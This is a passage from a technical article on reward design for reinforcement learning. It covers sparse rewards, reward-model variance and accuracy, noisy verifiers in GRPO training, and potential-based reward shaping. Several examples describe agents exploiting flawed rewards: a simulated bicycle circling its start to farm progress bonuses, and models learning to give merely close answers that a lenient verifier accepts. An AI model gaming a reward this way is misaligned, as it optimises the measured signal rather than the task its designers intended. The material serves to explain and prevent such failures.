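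This test also left out every case in which the algorithm failed with either the original reward or the new one. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a new reward can turn failure into success, which is when it would help a designer most.

### Chance and generalisation

The original version of the effective horizon also covers only deterministic environments, and it treats each step as a separate problem, while a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar states. For the first 30 steps of the Atari game Pong, the effective horizon predicts that learning will take about 5 billion steps. GORP needed more than 80 million, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in later rallies.

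A follow-up by Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, addresses part of both problems. It added randomness to the same 155 environments by making the agent repeat its previous action 25 per cent of the time. GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, so it solved only 26. A new algorithm, SQIRL, also explores at random but trains a neural network to predict the returns, which lets it handle states it has never seen. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO.

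SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. This suggests that the three algorithms succeed for similar reasons. But the researchers tuned SQIRL separately for each environment, so the number of environments it solved is not a fair measure of how practical it is. They present it as a tool for explaining the other algorithms, not as a replacement for them.

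### Early rewards that point the wrong way

A sparse reward can be reliable even though it gives an agent little information. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal before time runs out, with no discount. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any action after which random play ever reaches the goal is one of the best available, because it keeps the goal within reach. The agent may need many attempts to find such an action, but it doesn't need to plan more than one step ahead.

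Adding a second reward can mislead the agent, even when the reward is correct. Suppose the twenty-step task also gives 0.75 for starting with the wrong action, after which the agent can earn nothing more. If the designer values this smaller reward at 0.75, the reward is still correct, and the best policy still earns 1 by completing the full sequence. But an agent that acts randomly after its first move earns 0.75 if it starts with the wrong action and an average of only about 0.000002 if it starts with the right one.

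More attempts don't help, because they only make the averages more accurate, and the accurate averages are higher for the wrong action. Planning further ahead doesn't help either until the plan covers the whole task. An agent that plans 19 steps perfectly and leaves the last one to chance still values the right start at only 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that the exhaustive part of the search, $k$, sometimes has to be as long as the task.

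This agent fails because it always chooses the action that the random policy's Q-function values most highly. This rule gives the best policy in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO solved 80 of those 104 (77 per cent), but only 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent).

An environment can also end up in the second group without a tempting early reward, because random play undervalues any action that leads to reward only if the agent follows it with skilful moves. PPO can fail even in the first group when rewards are too rare, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, where one step of planning would be enough if the agent could make enough attempts.

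The length of each attempt can determine whether an agent learns the best policy, even when the reward stays the same. In the Atari game Breakout, when attempts last 20 steps, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action that would score best on average if it played randomly afterwards. PPO found the best policy in this case after 48,000 steps of training. An agent must plan four steps ahead when attempts last 30 steps, and 105 steps ahead when they last 200. PPO did not find the best policy within 5 million steps of training in either case, though it may still have played well, because the test counted any score below the maximum as a failure.

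### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is a standard test problem that shows how a penalty can mislead an agent. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag at the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to build momentum.

Suppose the designer wants the car to reach the flag without wasting fuel. Reaching the flag earns 100, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the throttle, which runs from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full forward). A policy that reaches the flag after 100 steps at full throttle earns 90, and one that leaves the car parked earns 0, so the reward ranks the two correctly.

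But an agent that has never reached the flag has only received the penalty for using the throttle. If it sets the throttle at random for 1,000 steps, the penalty totals about 33, so random driving scores better than standing still only if it reaches the flag in roughly a third of attempts. Among failed attempts, those with less throttle score higher. A policy gradient algorithm therefore reduces the throttle, which makes the car even less likely to reach the flag, and eventually the agent learns to stand still.

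A smaller penalty might not solve the problem. GRPO, for example, rescales the rewards within each group. Before the first success, the attempts in a group differ only in their penalties, so a penalty of 0.001 can change the policy as much as one of 0.1.

The same thing happens if the designer subtracts the car's distance from the flag at every step until the car reaches it. Reaching the flag stops the penalties, so the best policy still gets there. But backing up the opposite slope increases the distance, so it looks like a mistake until the car has gone far enough for the extra momentum to help.

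The more common version of Mountain Car gives a reward of −1 per step, whatever the car does. Failed attempts of the same length then have the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer staying still. This reward still gives the agent little guidance toward the flag, but it doesn't push it in the wrong direction.

### Starting with a policy that sometimes succeeds

If random play almost never finds a reward, the designer can keep the reward and give the agent a better starting policy. For tasks in which the only reward is for reaching a goal, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

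$$H \le 1 + \log_A\frac{\ln(2T)}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the lowest chance that the starting policy reaches the goal from any point where the goal is still reachable. If a better starting policy raises $p$ from one in a million to one in a hundred, the bound on the number of steps falls by a factor of 10,000.

*PriorZero* (2026) applies this idea to text adventure games by using a language model to guide a planning agent's choices. In two of the four games, the guided agent reached high scores much earlier than UniZero, a similar agent without the language model. In a third, UniZero led at first but later fell behind. In the fourth, *Zork I*, the guided agent ended with a higher score. The main comparisons used only three training runs each, so the sizes of these advantages are uncertain.

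Training a language model with a sparse reward also depends on a good starting policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so random search would be hopeless. A model already trained on human text starts with a far better chance of success.

A model can succeed too rarely to learn from a correct reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used a sparse reward to train models to produce a target quotation. A model that already succeeded about 3.5 per cent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 per cent never learned it. Models learned quickly if they had first been taught the quotation directly.

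The paper has limited evidence for describing this as a strict threshold. The two models also differed in size and generation, and the chance of finding a success depends on how many answers the algorithm samples. In a group of eight answers, a model with a 3.5 per cent success rate has about a 25 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 0.5 per cent, the chance is about 4 per cent, which is low but could still allow learning if training continued for long enough.

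Hints can make that first success more likely. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which the model first answers a question $K$ times without help and, if every answer is wrong, makes $K_g$ more attempts with hints. If $p$ is the chance of success without a hint and $s$ is the chance with one, the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}$$

With eight attempts of each kind, $p$ at 0.5 per cent and $s$ at 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 59 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for sixteen attempts without hints. Hints raise this chance whenever $s$ is greater than $p$. The formula covers only finding a success, and the model must still learn to solve the problems without hints. In the paper's simulation, training without hints taught the model the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones.

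*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) examines the extreme case in which none of the model's sampled answers is correct. The existing methods it compares all stayed at zero success on the test set. Training worked when the researchers mixed in easier examples, probably because the model learned skills from them that gave it some chance on the harder ones. The reward still depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

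## Rewards that barely separate good attempts from bad ones

An agent can receive plenty of correct rewards and still learn very little if the attempts its policy is likely to make all score about the same. A policy gradient method then has little basis for favouring one attempt over another, even when the reward ranks them correctly.

The extreme case is a group of attempts with identical scores. If a verifier gives every answer in a GRPO group 1, or every answer 0, all the advantages are 0 and the question contributes nothing to the update. When a model answers correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ answers get the same reward is

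$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives the following figures.

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that all eight rewards agree | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 0.001 |

At a success rate of 0.001, the difficulty is finding a rare success. But a question the model almost always gets right is just as uninformative. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in an idealised model of GRPO, the success rate on a question rises at a speed proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. Learning is fastest at 0.5, where it is about 4,000 times as fast as at 0.001.

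DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, according to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). This keeps those groups out of the update, but the model still has to generate them. At a success rate of 0.001, it would take about 125 groups of eight, or 1,000 answers, to get one usable group.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Exact ties are less common when a reward model supplies the rewards, because it can return any number on a scale. But its scores can still be so close together that learning almost stops. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how accurately a reward model ranks outputs from how far apart it scores them.

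*Accuracy* is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Developers usually judge reward models by this measure. *Reward variance* describes how widely the rewards spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce for a prompt:

$$\text{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-\mathbb{E}[r])^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\right]$$

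Here $y$ and $y'$ are two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Suppose a policy produces four answers with equal probability.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Cautious reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 100% | 0.000125 |
| Careless reward model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 83% | 0.05 |

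The cautious model ranks every pair correctly but has 400 times less variance than the careless one, which gets one pair in six wrong.

### Why low variance slows learning

Policy gradient methods change the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction of the gradient, which is an average over the policy's outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

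Each output's term in the gradient moves the parameters towards making that output more likely, in proportion to its advantage $A(y)$. When all the likely outputs score about the same, their advantages are close to 0 and so is the gradient. An excellent but very unlikely output adds little, because the gradient weights each term by its output's probability.

Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues turns this into a minimum training time. Let $t$ be the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, and average the reward variance of the starting policy over the training prompts $x$. Then

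$$t \ge C \cdot \left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{Var}[r]\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

The constant $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an output, the network and the strength of any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly once training begins. The main step of the proof rules this out by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a long time, and the true reward also rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. The theorem gives only a minimum learning time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

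### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Theorem 2 compares two reward models for the same starting policy. The first is perfectly accurate but gives nearly the same reward to every output the policy is likely to produce. Moving these rewards closer together can make learning arbitrarily slow without changing the ranking. The second gives one good output a much higher reward than the rest and ranks almost everything else wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2 per cent. The policy still shifts quickly towards the good output, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by that output's starting probability.

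The proof covers simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for every output, and it shows only that such reward models exist. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost every level of accuracy, some reward models train policies well and others train them badly. Accuracy still affects where training ends up, and in some uses only accuracy matters. If a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the size of the gaps between scores makes no difference.

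The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a question has two good answers, one using algebra and one using a diagram. One reward model gives a high reward only to the algebraic answer, and another only to the diagram. A policy that often uses algebra but almost never draws will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often draws but almost never uses algebra. By Theorem 3, this difference in training time can also be arbitrarily large.

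### Tests on language models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model in place of human judgement to supply the "true" reward. They trained five proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of outputs, varying the number of prompts whose outputs came from the policy rather than from a public dataset. They made a sixth reward model by shrinking the differences in true reward between outputs without changing their ranking, and put all the rewards on a common scale.

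| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% own outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% own outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% own outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% own outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
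| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. All five proxies had higher variance than the true reward, and for the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of them raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. The lead was temporary, because training on a proxy stopped raising the true reward sooner and could eventually lower it.

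After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative one is partly due to including a perfectly accurate model designed to give a poor training signal. The results support using both measures, but they don't show that accuracy is harmful.

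Another experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several language models. The reward model that increased true reward the most differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

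### Does normalising the rewards help?

If the differences between rewards are too small, the algorithm can enlarge them, as GRPO does by dividing them by the group's standard deviation. The cautious reward model in the four-answer example shrank every difference by the same factor of 20, so this division gives the four answers exactly the advantages they would have had under the true reward.

Normalising cannot create a difference where there is none. If eight answers all earn 0, they still earn 0 after multiplication by 1,000.

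GRPO's normalisation of rewards within each group can also amplify errors in the reward model. Suppose two answers deserve rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, and the reward model adds a random error to each with a standard deviation of 0.05. It will rank them correctly only about 56 per cent of the time. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however small the gap. About 44 per cent of the updates would therefore favour the worse answer at full strength. If the answers deserved 0.50 and 0.70, that would happen about 0.2 per cent of the time.

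Even when the reward model makes no errors, a few sampled outputs give only a rough estimate of the gradient. When the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimate may be noise, and multiplying the rewards enlarges the noise along with the gradient. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling up the rewards did not change the pattern of results. They suggest that scaling might work better with more outputs per prompt, which would make the estimate more precise, or that developers could train reward models to leave wider gaps between good and bad outputs.

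### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can also blur the difference between good and bad answers by making mistakes. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. If these happen at random with rates FNR and FPR, a correct answer earns an average reward of $1-\text{FNR}$ and a wrong one earns FPR. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

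A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1. A verifier with a $J$ of 0 gives no information about whether an answer is correct, and one with a negative $J$ is more likely to reward a wrong answer than a correct one. Rad and colleagues show that the sign of $J$ determines whether GRPO makes correct answers more or less likely, and its size affects how fast.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems, using groups of eight and adding random errors to the verdicts. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. The calculated speed in the table comes from applying the same reasoning to groups of eight, for a question the model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time.

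| FPR | FNR | $J$ | Calculated speed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 100% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 60% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 33% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 26% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 0% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | −8% | 0.2% |

The order matches the calculation, but the collapse in the last row is much worse than predicted. One possible reason is that the training software gave 0 to answers over the length limit, which may have added more false negatives as the model got worse.

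False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. Most answers to a hard question are wrong, so a high FPR affects more answers than a high FNR does. The calculation shows that false negatives slow learning more on a question that the model gets right 90 per cent of the time. Rad and colleagues link their finding to a formula for late training, but that formula also implies that false negatives are the greater obstacle once a model is nearly always right.

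They conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as $J$ is positive. Their runs lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. By their own analysis, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy would make a noisy run level off at a lower accuracy. Slow training also leaves a developer with a fixed budget with a worse model, even if a longer run would have caught up.

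Real verifiers make many such errors. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected, and found that 38.5 per cent were correct. Many differed from the reference answer only in wording, formatting or notation. These rejections can make a useful group useless by leaving every answer in it unrewarded. Early in training, the checker found no correct answer for 50 per cent of questions, while a check by language models found none for 35 per cent. In the 15 per cent of questions that account for the difference, the model had succeeded at least once but received no reward.

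How errors are distributed matters as well as how many there are. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple programming problems. When they reversed the verdicts for whole groups of answers 10 per cent of the time, the final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 without errors. Reversing verdicts for individual answers at the same rate lowered the score to 0.863, though that figure comes from only two runs.

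Reversing the rewards of a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens 10 per cent of the time, the average update keeps its direction and 80 per cent of its normal size. Reversing individual rewards can also create differences in a group that had none. A group of eight wrong answers should produce no update, but if each reward has a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, there is a 57 per cent chance that at least one answer earns a reward. If exactly one does, GRPO's normalisation gives that wrong answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an evenly split group.

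Errors shared across a group of answers can also erase the difference in reward between correct and wrong ones. If a verifier rejects all the correct answers in a group with probability 0.2 and, independently, accepts all the wrong ones with probability 0.1, Plesner and colleagues' formula gives a group containing both kinds a 72 per cent chance of keeping its advantages. The group has a 2 per cent chance of having them reversed and a 26 per cent chance of receiving identical rewards.

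Errors that follow a pattern can have a more lasting effect because the model can learn the pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect verifier. When it accepted answers that were merely close, the models soon learned to give close answers. By about step 50 nearly every answer earned full reward, so rewards within each group no longer differed usefully and progress stopped at a lower level.

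Some results do not fit the theory based on $J$. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of questions, close to the 75.9 per cent it reached with no rewards reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 per cent reversed, although this gives a $J$ of 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The model may have seen the test questions before, or the limit that GRPO places on each update may have reinforced habits it already had. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer test, so they are weak evidence that a model can learn mathematics from an uninformative reward.

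### Errors that speed up learning

Some errors in a reward function are harmless, and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on policy gradient training. A wrong reward usually does little harm if it is below the policy's current average reward, because training makes the output less likely anyway. An error also matters little if the policy almost never produces the output. The harmful errors give too much reward to bad outputs that the policy is already likely to produce.

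A reward error can help by giving too little reward to a mediocre output. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.001. A mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.818, so the best and mediocre answers both have large positive advantages, 1.818 and 1.618. But the push on each answer is proportional to its probability times its advantage, so it is 89 times stronger for the mediocre answer. The policy soon gives that answer almost every time. Nearly all attempts then score 0.8, so the reward variance is close to 0 and learning stalls.

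If the designer lowers the reward for the mediocre answer to −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it. The policy learns faster even though the reward function is less accurate. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is initially rare enough. Their proof assumes exact gradients and, in its basic form, that learning one answer does not affect the others. If the two answers have enough in common, learning the mediocre one does not necessarily delay learning the best one.

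They used these ideas to adjust the usual accuracy measure so that it ignores ranking errors in which the worse outputs still score below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the larger gain. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4, so developers still could not rely on it to choose a reward model.

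The same reasoning applies to partial credit, which sped up the search in the twenty-step task but can also hold a model back. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, using either a partial-credit reward of 0.5 for each instruction followed or an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit sometimes succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, even when one instruction was much easier, so the starting success rates are not enough to choose between the rewards.

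## Extra rewards for progress and what they do to learning and behaviour

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help the agent find the goal, they rewarded it for riding in the right direction, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). Each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius takes a bicycle about 40 metres closer to a distant goal, which earned the agent rewards, and then about 40 metres further away, which was not penalised.

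Randløv and Alstrøm were using reward shaping, which comes from animal training. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and later only for bringing them. Trainers can stop rewarding the early steps once the dog has learned them, but a fixed reward function keeps rewarding them throughout training. Parr describes a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball and can earn more by touching it repeatedly than by trying to score.

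### A round trip that pays

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to a chain of four positions and a goal. Every step along the chain gives a reward of −1, and the step from the fourth position to the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus of 3 for going forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
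| With the bonus and a matching loss for going back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, an agent gains 1 every time it goes forward and back. If there is no discount and no time limit, it can earn unlimited reward this way, so the best policy never enters the goal.

Discounting can hide the fault. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going back and forth forever from the first position returns about 51, while riding straight to the goal returns about 103. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the returns are about 501 and 106. A designer could test this reward at the lower setting and find that it works, then raise $\gamma$ to give later rewards more weight and end up with an agent that never reaches the goal.

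The matching loss removes the problem at any discount close to 1. A round trip again reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added the extra rewards, and the agent still gets an immediate reward for each step in the right direction.

### Rewarding differences in potential

The last row of the table follows from giving the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewarding the agent for the change in its number. Such an assignment of numbers to states is a potential function, $\Phi$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds

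$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward $R$. Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This holds for any bounded potential function, even a badly chosen one.

The proof takes a few lines. Start with the Bellman equation for the original task and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the average and take it away again inside the maximum, where it makes no difference to which action is best:

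$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

Now write $\hat Q(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The equation becomes

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R + F(s,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')\right]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With $\gamma$ below 1 it has only one solution, so $\hat Q$ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. In any state, $\hat Q$ differs from $Q^*$ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action, so shaping does not change which action is best.

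Adding up the shaping rewards over an attempt gives a second way to see the result. Each state's potential enters the sum once when the agent arrives and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. Only the two ends survive:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 and every policy gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. This kind of shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies from a given starting state, so it passes the strict ranking test for misspecification.

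Potential-based shaping also fixes the problem in the column of cells, where a bonus of 0.25 for entering cell 3 made it best never to finish. Suppose cell 3 has a potential of 0.278 and every other cell, including the goal, has a potential of 0. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, entering cell 3 still adds 0.25 to the reward, but leaving it now subtracts 0.278. Starting from cell 3, moving between cells 2 and 3 forever gives a return of −0.278, while entering the goal gives 0.722. Entering the goal is better by exactly 1, the same difference as with the original reward.

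### What the theorem says about other forms of shaping

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without the potential-based form may lead to a suboptimal policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. This shows only that no other form is safe in every task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the reading that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

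The reasoning is simplest without discounting. Suppose an agent can get from A to B by two routes, and the shaping rewards add up to 3 along the first and 1 along the second. In a task where the original reward favours the second route by 1, the extra 2 from shaping makes the first route better by 1, which changes the best policy. To rule this out for every task, the shaping rewards must have the same total along every route between the same two states. That total is then the difference between two numbers, one attached to each end state, which makes the shaping potential-based.

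A designer who knows more about the task has more freedom in choosing extra rewards. In Klassen's chain, a round trip loses reward overall if the forward bonus is below 2, so the best policy still goes to the goal even without a matching penalty for stepping back. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that every non-trivial environment has some safe shaping rewards outside the potential-based form. The designer has to know enough about the penalties and the available moves to find them.

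### The first gridworld tests

Ng and colleagues tested their method on square grids, with the agent and the goal starting in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and rewards were not discounted. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal got about 0.8 squares closer per step. A square $d$ moves from the goal was therefore about $d/0.8$ steps away, so they set its potential to $-d/0.8$, which is −22.5 for a square 18 moves away.

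They also tried a potential half as large, which underestimates the remaining steps by half. Agents learned faster with either potential than with no shaping, so even a rough estimate helped.

In a second grid the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included the flags collected so far. With $n$ for that number and $t$ for an estimate of the number of steps needed, the potential was

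$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5-n-0.5}{5}\,t$$

Each flag raises this potential by $t/5$. If $t$ is 40, the agent gains 8 whenever it picks up the right flag, but it gets no guidance about how to reach the next one. Even this crude potential made learning faster, and so did a more finely tuned version. A designer can write this kind of potential function by listing the stages of a task, without knowing how to get from one to the next.

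### Other changes that leave the best behaviour alone

Ng and colleagues mention one other safe change, known from utility theory, which is to multiply all rewards by a positive number and add a constant. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$. In a task that can end, however, it favours longer attempts if $c$ is positive and shorter ones if $c$ is negative. Adding 0.2 to every reward in the column makes wandering for ever worth 2, more than the 1.2 for entering the goal from cell 3.

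Müller and Kudenko explain this in terms of potentials in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Adding $c$ to every reward has the same effect as a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$, except on the last step. In the column, that potential is −2. Potential-based shaping would therefore give the agent 2 for entering the goal, but a constant bonus gives it only 0.2.

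A designer can also change how a reward depends on chance. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewarding them with 0 and 2 gives every policy the same expected return as rewarding each with 1. Lowering the reward for an action that was already inferior also keeps the best policies optimal, though it may change the ranking of the others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to cover all the changes that preserve optimal policies.

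### Time limits

Most training runs cut attempts off after a fixed number of steps, and the proof doesn't automatically cover this. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the shaped return of an attempt $\tau$ that stops after $H$ steps:

$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^H\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's policy affects where it is when time runs out, so the potential of the final state, which is added to the total reward, can differ between policies. Suppose the goal is worth 1, there is no discount, and the potential is 0 at the start, 2 in the square beside the goal and 0 in the goal. An agent that reaches the goal gets a total of 1, while one that waits in the square beside it until time runs out gets 2.

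*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the standard fix, which is to treat the potential as 0 wherever the attempt stops (Grześ, 2017). The waiting agent then loses its 2 on the last step. But if the original reward is 0 outside the goal, all attempts that miss the goal then have the same return, whether the agent got close or went the wrong way. The 2023 paper instead keeps the potential at the cut-off and relies on the rest of its training procedure to recover the optimal policy.

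The same arithmetic means that only some algorithms can benefit from shaping. Without a discount, strict potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every answer in a GRPO group, and GRPO removes that constant by subtracting the group's average. Shaping doesn't change the effective horizon either, because the effective horizon also depends on comparing the returns of whole attempts. Shaping helps algorithms such as Q-learning, which keep estimates for intermediate states and so can use the extra rewards before the outcome of the attempt is known.

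### One-time bonuses, loops and changing potentials

Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents an agent from collecting it repeatedly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which discusses rewards written by language models, notes that such a bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a direct route takes 10 steps, and a longer route takes 12 and passes a checkpoint. The direct route is better, with a total of −10 compared with −12. A one-time bonus of 3 at the checkpoint raises the longer route's total to −9, which makes it the better choice.

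For the checkpoint bonus to be potential-based, the state would have to record whether the agent had passed the checkpoint, and the 3 would have to be subtracted when the agent reached the goal. In the flag task, by contrast, every successful route has to collect all four flags, so one-time bonuses would add the same total to each route.

Without a discount, potential-based shaping gives nothing overall for going round in a loop. With a discount, a two-step loop that starts and ends in $s$ earns $-(1-\gamma^2)\Phi(s)$ in shaping rewards, which is positive when the potential is negative. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a potential of −10, it earns 1.9. Unlike in the bicycle example, looping still gives the agent no advantage, because an agent that starts in $s$ collects a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards over an endless attempt whatever it does. Bahrpeyma also distinguishes a shaping reward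 that is positive from one that makes a loop worthwhile.

The potential may even change during training. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with showing that the proof still works if the agent subtracts the potential that was in force when it left a state and adds the one in force when it arrived at the next:

$$F_k(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

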